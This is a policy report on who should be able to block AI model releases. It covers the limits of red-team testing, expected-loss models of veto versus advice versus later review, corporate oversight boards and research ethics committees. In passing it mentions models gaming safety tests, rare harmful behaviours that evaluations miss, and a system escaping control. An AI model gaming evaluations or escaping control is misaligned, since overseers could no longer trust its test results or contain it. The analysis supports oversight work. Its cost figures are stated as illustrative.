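A veto is useful only if the overseer can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much reassurance an overseer can draw from clean tests, meaning tests in which nothing goes wrong. The answer depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the overseer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the overseer needs at least 915 clean tests for a harmful behaviour that appears once in 100 attempts. The number rises to 9,204 for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts, and to 92,097 for one that appears once in 10,000. With current practice, evaluators can comfortably run 915 tests but not 92,097.

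Rare failures matter when many people use a model. A failure that happens once in 10,000 requests would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. Random testing before release will often miss it, and the developer's customers will find it within hours.

Tests are better at finding dangerous abilities than rare lapses. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, and they can concentrate on the attacks that worry them most instead of sampling at random. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, which is why OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An overseer might therefore have a fair chance of catching a model that can help with a major cyberattack, but a poor chance of catching one that misbehaves only in an unusual combination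 of circumstances.

### What a wrongful block costs

The victims of a wrongful block are hard to identify because they never saw the product that would have made them better off. Researchers have tried to measure such losses for delayed drugs. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorization, and conclude that authorization should be lenient wherever regulators use it.

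A developer whose model is vetoed can add safeguards and apply again, so the public often loses only some months of the model's benefits. In the meantime, people can use the models already on sale. The loss is greater if the vetoed model would have done something no existing model can do, or if officials keep asking for more evidence because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay.

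### An illustrative calculation

The five premises are matters of degree, and the calculation below shows how they trade off. All its values are illustrative. The amounts can be read as billions of dollars, but nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the AI model is unsafe | 0.02 |
| *H* | Harm if an unsafe model goes ahead | 500 |
| *d* | Share of unsafe models the overseer detects | 0.8 |
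| *f* | Share of safe models it wrongly judges unsafe | 0.1 |
| *K* | Cost of wrongly blocking a safe model | 5 |
| *c* | Cost of waiting for the overseer | 1 |
| *h* | Share of advice the developer follows | 0.5 |
| *r* | Share of the harm still avoidable when a later review acts | 0.9 or 0 |

With no oversight, the expected loss is the chance of harm times its size. A veto adds losses from delay and false alarms but prevents the harm from the dangerous models it blocks. Advice has the same effects on a smaller scale, because the developer sometimes ignores it. A review after release, with power to order withdrawal, avoids the delay but prevents only the harm that hasn't yet happened.

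| Arrangement | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | *pH* | 10 |
| Veto | *c* + *pH*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*fK* | 3.49 |
| Advice | *c* + *pH*(1 − *dh*) + (1 − *p*)*fhK* | 7.245 |
| Later review, *r* = 0.9 | *pH*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)*fK* | 3.29 |
| Later review, *r* = 0 | *pH*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)*fK* | 10.49 |

The veto's 3.49 consists of 1 for waiting, 2 for unsafe models the overseer misses and 0.49 for safe models it blocks. Later review does slightly better if it can still prevent 90% of the harm. If it can prevent none, it is worse than no oversight, because all it can do is withdraw safe models by mistake.

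The veto beats later review whenever *c* is less than *pHd*(1 − *r*), which with these values means whenever *r* is below 0.875. This condition closely resembles Arrow and Fisher's rule. If the overseer detected every danger and a later order could avoid none of the harm, it would reduce to comparing the cost of waiting with the expected harm. Because the terms multiply, a veto has no advantage over later review if the overseer detects nothing or if a later order could avoid all the harm, however great the harm.

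This comparison slightly understates the effectiveness of later review, which can draw on evidence from actual use. If the later reviewer detected 95% of unsafe models instead of 80%, the veto would be better only when *r* was below about 0.74.

Advice is never the best option in this calculation. If the overseer's objections do more good than harm on average, it is better for the developer to obey all of them, and if they do more harm than good, it is better to have no overseer. The case for advice must therefore rest on something else, such as the developer's ability to tell good objections from bad. But even a developer that rejected every false alarm would need to heed about 94% of the correct warnings for advice to work as well as a veto.

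An overseer could also have both powers, an arrangement similar to the combination of rules and liability studied by Shavell and by Kolstad and colleagues. If a later reviewer examines every model that isn't vetoed, with the same error rates and independently of the first decision, the expected loss falls to 2.49 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0, it rises to 3.93, so the second review isn't worth having. Assuming independence is optimistic, because reviewers who rely on the same tests will tend to miss the same dangers.

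### When a veto does harm

Whether a veto is worse than no oversight depends mostly on how many unsafe models the overseer catches and how much the public loses when it blocks a safe one. The table gives the expected loss under a veto for several combinations of these two values, with everything else as before. Where the loss is above 10, the veto is worse than no oversight.

| | *K* = 5 | *K* = 50 | *K* = 100 |
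|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer detects 80% | 3.49 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Overseer detects 30% | 8.49 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Overseer detects 10% | 10.49 | 14.9 | 19.8 |

With *K* at 5, the veto does harm once the overseer detects less than about 15% of unsafe models. If a competent overseer catches 80%, the veto does harm only when the harm from a wrongful block exceeds about 71, or one-seventh of the harm from the catastrophe itself. Giving a moderately skilled overseer a veto can therefore be justified for a product that people can easily do without for a few months, but not for one that would save a great many lives.

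The original example favours intervention because its average model does more harm than good. Blocking every model without looking at any of them would lose only 4.9, compared with 10 with no oversight. The case for the veto doesn't depend on this assumption, which a developer could fairly object to because most products are not like that. If *K* is 20, a blanket ban loses 19.6 and no oversight still loses 10, while the veto loses only 4.96 because the overseer can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

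### Strategy, rivals and defenders

The calculation leaves out any effect the arrangement has on the developer's behavior. The prospect of a veto might lead the developer to build safer models. If that halved *p*, the veto's expected loss would fall from 3.49 to about 2.5. The developer might instead learn to pass the tests without removing the danger. If detection fell from 80% to 40% as a result, the loss would rise to 7.49.

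The calculation also leaves out rivals abroad. When one country blocks a model, a company elsewhere may release something similar a few months later, so the veto prevents only part of the harm. In the example, the veto remains better than no oversight unless rivals would cause more than about 81% of the harm anyway. A national veto can therefore still be justified when the danger is one particular system escaping control, but it is harder to justify when the danger is a skill that every leading company is about to sell. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries changes each government's incentive to regulate.

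A model that can find software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so delaying its release can increase the harm if attackers are about to get an equivalent tool from somewhere else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders get access before everyone else, and counts both the losses from delay and the harm that builds up before general release. In its equations, the chance that the defenders finish deploying the model in time is 1 − *e*^(−*μτ*), where *τ* is the length of the period and *μ* is the rate at which they work. If deployment takes them six months on average, a six-month head start gives them a 63% chance of finishing, and a year gives them 86%. An overseer that can only approve or block a release would have to either leave those defenders without the model or give it to the attackers as well.

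## Boards created by companies

A company can give outsiders power over its decisions without waiting for a law. Meta, then called Facebook, did this by setting up the Oversight Board to judge what people may post on its platforms. Some AI developers have created bodies with a similar purpose, and OpenAI's can halt a release. In each case the company wrote the first version of the rules, so it is unclear how much of that power would survive a serious disagreement.

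### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over users' personal data and hate speech in Myanmar, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through a Delaware trust, which owns the company that employs the Board's staff. The first contribution was $130 million, and Meta selected the individual trustees, according to Lawfare. Contributions are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back if it dislikes a ruling.

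The trustees formally appoint the Board's members. A founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Meta chose many of the first members but that the Board now does its own recruiting. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), people consulted on the draft charter worried that the company would be able to remove members, and the final version gave that power to the trust.

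Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals, eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

When the Board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, but it may refuse. The Board has binding review over individual posts but no veto, because Meta has already removed the post or left it up by the time the Board takes the case.

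### What the Board has achieved

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. According to the annual report for 2024, 31 of that year's 65 decisions were "summary" decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind after the Board has selected a case. Meta had conceded a mistake in nearly half the cases before the Board ruled. The annual report doesn't give a total for overturned decisions. The share of summary decisions doesn't show how often Meta is wrong in general, because the Board looks for difficult or important cases.

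The Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes those Meta is only "exploring the feasibility of implementing".

The Board's more detailed count, from August 2025, is less flattering:

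| Status of recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done the work, or already did it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed the recommendation | 72 |

On these numbers, outsiders can confirm that Meta has fully carried out about 19% of the recommendations and at least partly carried out 34%. The 75% figure also counts work in progress and work Meta says it has done.

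Even so, the Board's advice has probably changed more than its binding rulings have. Its recommendations led Meta to make two changes that a ruling on one post could not have made. Meta began to label images and videos made or altered with AI, and Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content in 29 days of October 2024. Meta also relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word.

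### The Trump ruling and the 2025 policy changes

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, and referred the case to the Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's published rules included no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that the rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored the accounts in early 2023.

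The Board had made Facebook justify its treatment of Trump, but Facebook chose the new penalty. Facebook also refused to answer some of the Board's questions, including how its news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, so the Board had to judge the posts without being able to properly examine the system that had spread them.

The Board also used the case to recommend a crisis policy, which Meta introduced in August 2022. A later episode showed how much the Board depended on Meta for information. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. A Facebook whistleblower, not the Board, revealed the programme's scale. The Board then investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta changed how it chose users for the programme and reduced review delays.

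The limits of the Board's authority were plainer in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's US fact-checking programme and looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta did not need the Board's consent because these were policy changes, even though they affected far more posts than the Board will ever review. The Board criticised the changes sharply in April, when they had already been in force for months, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

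Meta later asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents this as a sign of the Board's growing influence. It may be, but Meta had already decided to build the product and could reject the Board's advice.

An AI developer could copy this arrangement and still keep every important decision for itself. For example, its board might be able to order the company to restore a banned customer's account but have no power over the model the customer uses. A model release is a single decision, like the removal of a post, but its effects are closer to those of the January 2025 changes. A board could stop a release only if it had a kind of binding power that Meta has never given up.

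### Living on the company's money

The founding member concedes that Meta is still the only contributor to the trust, but says this has not compromised the Board's independence. There is some evidence for this. Meta continued to fund the trust after the Board repeatedly overturned its decisions and publicly attacked a policy that Zuckerberg had announced in person.

However, irrevocable funding protects only the money already in the trust. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. A month later, the Board announced that Meta had committed enough additional money to keep it running through 2028, but did not disclose the amount.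 Tolomia cites a report that Meta had transferred only half of a portion of the 2028 money while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

Nobody has shown that the Board softened a ruling to keep its funding, and Meta may just want to spend less. But having to ask a company for more money every few years can influence a board's decisions even if the company never punishes it for one. The founding member proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could close a board by losing interest in it.

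Meta also has some control over whether the Board can take on other work. The Board wants to advise AI companies, but this would require changes to its governing documents, and Meta had not moved forward with them by May 2026, according to Tolomia.

### What Board members want from AI companies

Several Board members published proposals for AI developers in 2026. They know more than almost anyone about running such a body, but they also have an interest in the outcome, because the Board's main funder may leave and the Board has already begun to assess AI models. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes that work as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

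Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, each body would have irrevocable funding, a defined remit, members from around the world, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Each body would also judge the company against standards that executives could not change for convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this purpose. AI has no equally established standard for how much risk of a cyberattack or a pandemic is acceptable, so a board for an AI developer might have to rely on the company's own safety framework.

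The founding member also wants a body with the mandate and resources to anticipate risks, because one that waits for individual complaints is too slow for AI. According to Sina Finance (2026), the Oversight Board's open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), calls for an overseer that has a diverse membership, does not work in isolation, and is independent of the companies it oversees.

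Yoshino and Lemos and the founding member all ask for binding decisions, but none of them specifies a power to stop a model before its release. The Oversight Board has almost entirely reviewed decisions that the company had already made. A board can still restore a post if it rules a month late, but by then it can't undo the publication of model weights.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

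In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an oversight body with the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* noted that all of the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's board, so it was unclear how the committee could be independent. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, hold no other position at the company.

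Directors can be independent of management, and they have a legal right to information that an outside adviser would have to ask for. But the board is also responsible for the health of the business, and delaying a model can cost the company a lot of money.

OpenAI accepted stricter terms in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend its meetings as an observer. On safety and security matters, that board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

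The committee has a real veto over releases. It can override the company's thresholds, so a lenient safety framework does not limit it. Its separation from the business is weaker, because the rule that keeps Kolter off the for-profit board does not apply to the other members. The power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

The committee also has to learn of a danger in time. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) traced how information reached OpenAI's directors under the company's procedures at the time. The Safety Advisory Group could dismiss a risk that the Preparedness team had reported. The chief executive appointed the group's members, and nothing protected them from removal. The directors, who were supposed to act as a check on the chief executive, therefore relied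 on his appointees to tell them when to intervene.

Caputo models the remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the agency's income does not depend on Congress. The board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, protect their members from removal, and set aside funding for them that did not depend on the company's growth. This would slow decisions, which Caputo accepts as a drawback of regulation.

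### Anthropic's trust and Google's council

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and elect directors to its board. Yoshino and Lemos report that directors chosen by the trust now hold a majority. Those directors could replace the chief executive or order the company to hold back a model. The trustees themselves cannot veto a training run or a release. If they disagree with the directors about one, their main recourse is to choose different directors.

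The trust's power to choose a majority of the board may be stronger than it sounds, because it gives the chief executive a reason to listen to the trustees. But it is slow, and outsiders can't tell how secure it is. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the trust because its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it.

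In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central promise of its safety policy, not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. The founding member of Meta's Board cites this as evidence that companies keep their own rules only when convenient. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The trust publishes so little that the public cannot know whether the trustees agreed with the change or objected and lost.

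In March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside body with no power to block anything. Google had created the council by announcement and could end it the same way. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, recounts that the company shut it down about a week after announcing it, after employees and others objected to some of its members.

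| Body | Power over a model release | Who chooses its members | Does it publish its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | None | The Board recruits, after Meta chose many of the first members | Yes, with reasons |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | OpenAI's nonprofit board | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through the directors it elects | The existing trustees | No |
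| Google's external council | None | Google | It closed before it had any to publish |

### Whether any of them has stopped a release

None of these bodies has publicly stopped the release of an AI model. OpenAI's committee reportedly reviewed the o1 model before OpenAI released it in 2024. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI presented its August 2026 pause over Astra as the company's own decision. An overseer can have influence without publicly refusing anything, as the merger cases showed, but OpenAI's committee would have the same public record if it had approved every release.

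Advisers with no veto provided the clearest case of outsiders stopping a technology company's product. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board on them. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues, and Axon then paused the project. The resignations embarrassed the company because they were public and nearly unanimous. But the members could resign only once, and the board effectively ceased to exist.

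### How a veto changes who gets the job

Giving a safety adviser a veto may change whom an AI developer appoints. A company may be willing to employ someone who is blunt, technically brilliant and often right because it can overrule the advice. If it must give the adviser the power to stop a product worth billions of dollars, it may look for someone calmer who has good relations with management and is unlikely to cause trouble. An adviser without a veto may therefore find more of the dangers than the person the company would choose to hold one.

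The earlier calculation comparing vetoes with advice can illustrate the difference. If the adviser detects 80% of unsafe models and the developer follows the advice half the time, a veto holder would have to detect more than about 42% of them to be the better choice. That threshold would be much higher if the developer followed nearly all of the advice.

Having a veto can also change how the same person behaves. An adviser can easily mention a suspicion, but a veto holder who acts on one may have to defend a delay of several months. Employees may also be more guarded with someone who can stop their project. Schuett and colleagues raise a related worry about ethics boards in general, which is that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board to do it.

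OpenAI's history gives the objection some support. In November 2023 its directors used their greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned within days and most of those directors left. Caputo judges that their replacements seemed less worried about catastrophic harm. Although the board's power had not affected the choice of the original directors, its use of that power affected the choice of their replacements.

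Google's council provoked a fight over its membership even though it could only give advice. Companies have reasons to prefer agreeable overseers whatever powers they grant, and a veto strengthens those reasons. The objection is therefore strongest when the company makes the appointments. Management has much less opportunity to choose docile overseers if an independent body appoints the veto holder or existing members choose their successors.

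A developer can also keep the blunt adviser by having one group look for dangers and report what it finds, while another decides whether to block the release. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, describes what the first group would need. It calls on every frontier developer to embed several outside organisations, which would keep full editorial control and could disagree publicly with each other and with the company. No developer could own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings. If their reports went directly to the veto holder, a cautious appointee would find it harder to claim ignorance of a danger.

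### What makes a private veto real

Access to evidence deserves priority. Meta's Board has most of the other protections, but it admits in its five-year review that it relies on Meta's cooperation and never gets as much access as it would like. A body with a veto over an AI release would need the right to question staff, see unedited test results and commission its own tests. It should also be able to block the release over a refusal to answer. Otherwise the company could weaken the veto by choosing what to disclose.

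Trustees need protection against being denied reappointment as well as against dismissal. A rule that they can be dismissed only for cause gives them little protection if their terms last a year and someone who dislikes their decisions controls reappointment. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove the pressure of an annual vote. Long, staggered terms would be safer, and the technical staff who supply the evidence should have the same protection.

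The amount of money in the trust matters less than when it runs out. A board in the last year of its funding would risk its own existence by blocking an important model, whereas a board with five years of funding left could do so more safely. To reduce this risk, contributions could renew automatically, or several developers could pay into a common fund under a formula that none of them could change alone.

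Publishing reasons is harder for AI than for social media, because a full account of why a model is dangerous might help someone misuse it. But a committee could announce that it had delayed a model, and give the type of risk and the conditions for release, without including the technical details. It could also publish its reasons for approving a model, so that outsiders could check whether it had considered a danger that later materialised. OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power of the bodies compared here, but outsiders cannot assess that power because the committee's decisions are secret.

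All these protections are weaker if the company can rewrite the document that contains them. OpenAI made its 2025 commitments to two state officials who supervise charities and can take it to court, a safeguard that neither Yoshino and Lemos nor the founding member asks for. Such outside enforcers cannot make a timid committee use its veto, but they can make it much harder for the company to remove the veto after the committee has used it.

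## Research ethics committees

Unlike Meta, which can stop funding its Oversight Board, an American university cannot overrule its research ethics committee. For half a century, most medical studies on people have needed approval from one of these committees, officially called institutional review boards, before starting. The committee must judge a study from only its plan and perhaps some earlier results. An overseer deciding whether an AI training run may start would be in much the same position.

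### How the committees got a veto

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began a study of how syphilis develops. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men who needed it until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972.

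Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The Act required any institution seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up a committee to review it, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (1996) describes rules that developed piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely in response to disclosures of dangerous or controversial research. In 1981 the FDA extended the review requirement to trials outside institutions, such as those in doctors' private offices. In 1991 the health department and other agencies adopted a shared set of rules, known as the Common Rule.

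A committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. *IRB review of research*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the committee to approve a study, require changes or refuse. It may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and participants will give informed consent. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond (*28 C.F.R. § 46.109*, the Justice Department's version of the rule).

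The committee must approve a study before it starts, and its reviews remain binding once the study is under way. It must re-examine riskier studies at least once a year. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it can also suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

University officials may forbid a study that the committee has approved, but the Code's section on *Review by Institution* bars them from approving one that it has not. The FDA's rule, *Review by institution* in the eCFR, has almost the same wording. A dean who wants the grant money therefore cannot overrule the committee's refusal. The university can still put pressure on the committee, many of whose members are its employees. Federal rules do not require committees to manage conflicts with their institution's business interests,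 but four of the five non-commercial committees in GAO's sample did so voluntarily, by excluding people who raise research money.

### Changes, delays and disagreements

The federal registry of review boards records roughly how many studies each board handles but not how many it refuses, so it can't be used to calculate a national refusal rate. Even the study counts are unreliable. GAO found 96 organisations that had reported the same number of studies for each of their boards. One had entered the combined total for its eight boards under each board.

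Requests for changes are better documented. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues examined 104 reviews by 20 committees at 10 large medical institutions. The committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% did not discuss ways of reducing it. These figures suggest that the committees spent much of their effort on paperwork. They don't prove that half the reviews reached the wrong answer, because a committee might skip a topic that the application had already dealt with well.

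In a RAND study of 263 government, hospital and university committees in 2017 and 2018, cited by GAO, the average time from submission to full-committee approval ranged from about 25 days at government committees to about 44 days at university committees. Commercial committees seem to be faster. In GAO's small sample, two commercial committees reported taking about 3 weeks and two others about 18. University committees meet less often and rely largely on unpaid members with other jobs. Some also try to improve a study's design, which takes longer and does not necessarily make anyone safer.

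Committees can also disagree about the same study. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, a 2008 paper, attributes this to differences in knowledge, procedures and interpretation of the rules. It adds that worries about local liability can lead committees to impose unnecessary standards. GAO found much sharper disagreement when it sent a fake study to three committees.

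### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators sent their plan to three commercial committees that required little initial paperwork.

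The first committee asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". It accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, without checking the agency's online database. The second committee asked for the results of animal tests that had never been done. The third unanimously rejected the study, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three committees questioned the forged licence. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the first committee as Coast IRB, which promised reforms and later closed.

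The investigators also created a fake committee, with invented officials and only a mailbox for an address. They registered it with the health department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials that involved invasive surgery. The department was receiving about 300 registrations a month, plus about 300 applications from research institutions, and had three employees to review them all.

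Three committees are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since GAO chose ones that required little paperwork. Still, the test showed that a dishonest company could keep applying until it found a careless committee.

Commercial committees have done a growing share of the work since then. GAO found that they reviewed 25% of the drug research in an FDA database in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although FDA officials said the pandemic may have reduced the work of university and hospital committees. Two private-equity-owned firms, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the commercial reviews in 2021, which covered roughly 44% of all the research in the data.

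A commercial committee that often refuses studies may lose customers, but some of the people GAO interviewed praised the training and resources at the large firms. University committees have conflicts too. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, 25% of academic committee members who reported conflicts of interest had voted on the studies involved. FDA inspections found the most serious class of violation at 7% of commercial committees and 4% of committees overall. But an FDA assessment completed in 2024 found that commercial committees made up less than 5% of those the agency selected for inspection, though they reviewed about half of the research it regulates. GAO reports that the FDA now plans to inspect each commercial committee at least once every five years.

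### One committee or several

Twenty committees used to review the same plan for a trial at 20 hospitals, and each could require different changes. The National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it expected a single committee to review each multi-site study it funded. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required this for most federally funded studies involving more than one institution, and the FDA proposed a similar rule in 2022. A single committee avoids duplicate work and contradictory demands, but if it misses a danger, no second committee is likely to catch it. The Government Accountability Office found that the effect of single-committee review on participants was unclear.

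To see what a second reviewer adds, suppose that each reviewer stops 80% of unsafe proposals and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, as in the earlier veto calculation, and that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Unsafe proposals stopped | Safe proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 96% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 64% | 1% |

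The last row describes an applicant who can go to a second reviewer after a refusal. This option makes the public less safe than having only one reviewer. A law that allows several reviewers therefore needs to make every refusal binding, or at least require applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

### Whether participants are safer

After 50 years, nobody knows how much harm the committees prevent. GAO cites four reviews, including Abbott and Grady's *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), that point to the lack of validated measures of how well committees protect participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) found 198 papers, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

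In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department examine ways of measuring the committees' effectiveness. By December 2025, officials had held public meetings and consulted experts but had not adopted a new measure. One option was to send committees mock studies and see whether they noticed the problems, much as GAO's investigators had done.

Critics argue that research ethics committees delay useful research and concentrate on forms. The committees' incentives make this worse, because a committee may be investigated if it approves a fatal study but faces no penalty if it blocks a harmless one. Federal inspectors can add to the problem, because they can find missing minutes or missing written procedures more easily than poor judgment. Missing minutes and procedures were the most common failings in the FDA's formal letters to committees between 2010 and 2021.

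Defenders can reply that refusal rates understate the committees' influence, as they do in merger review, because a researcher who expects a refusal may redesign a study or never propose it. In the case of GAO's fake device, for example, the investigators withdrew their plan from the second committee because they couldn't answer its questions, so a count of refusals would have missed a dangerous study that the committee had stopped.

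But committees could also deter good studies, and those losses are equally hard to count. Mock studies could measure how often committees detect a danger, but not how many studies they deter.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

An accident with an altered virus could kill people who never agreed to take part in a study. The US government has mostly controlled research on such viruses through conditions on its grants, which give it considerable influence over universities but much less over privately funded laboratories.

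In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter control of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, experiments that make a virus or other biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH responded that June that it would end funding for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for other such research until a new policy was in place.

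The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as increased transmissibility or the revival of an extinct agent, if the consequences for society could be serious. When it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency then decides. The body can therefore delay a project by not responding, but it has no formal power to veto it.

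Researchers classify their own projects first, so they could avoid review. To discourage this, each year the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. If their work may have become the prohibited kind, researchers must also stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

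According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy mostly does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, but it applies once someone proposes to make such an agent.

The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The body that would review such projects did not exist when the suspension began, so the researchers had no reviewer to whom they could argue that their work was safe.

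The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control, but he thinks the new policy could be too lax or too strict. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

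Local committees will probably remain important. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes strengthening the role of biosafety committees at research institutions and extending NIH's rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. Like the existing rules, the new ones would apply only to institutions that receive NIH support.

### Approving the start of a training run

The rule that officials may add a refusal but not overturn one would be easy to apply to AI. A developer's directors could cancel a training run the overseer had approved but could not start one it had refused. The overseer should also have to give written reasons and hear the developer's reply.

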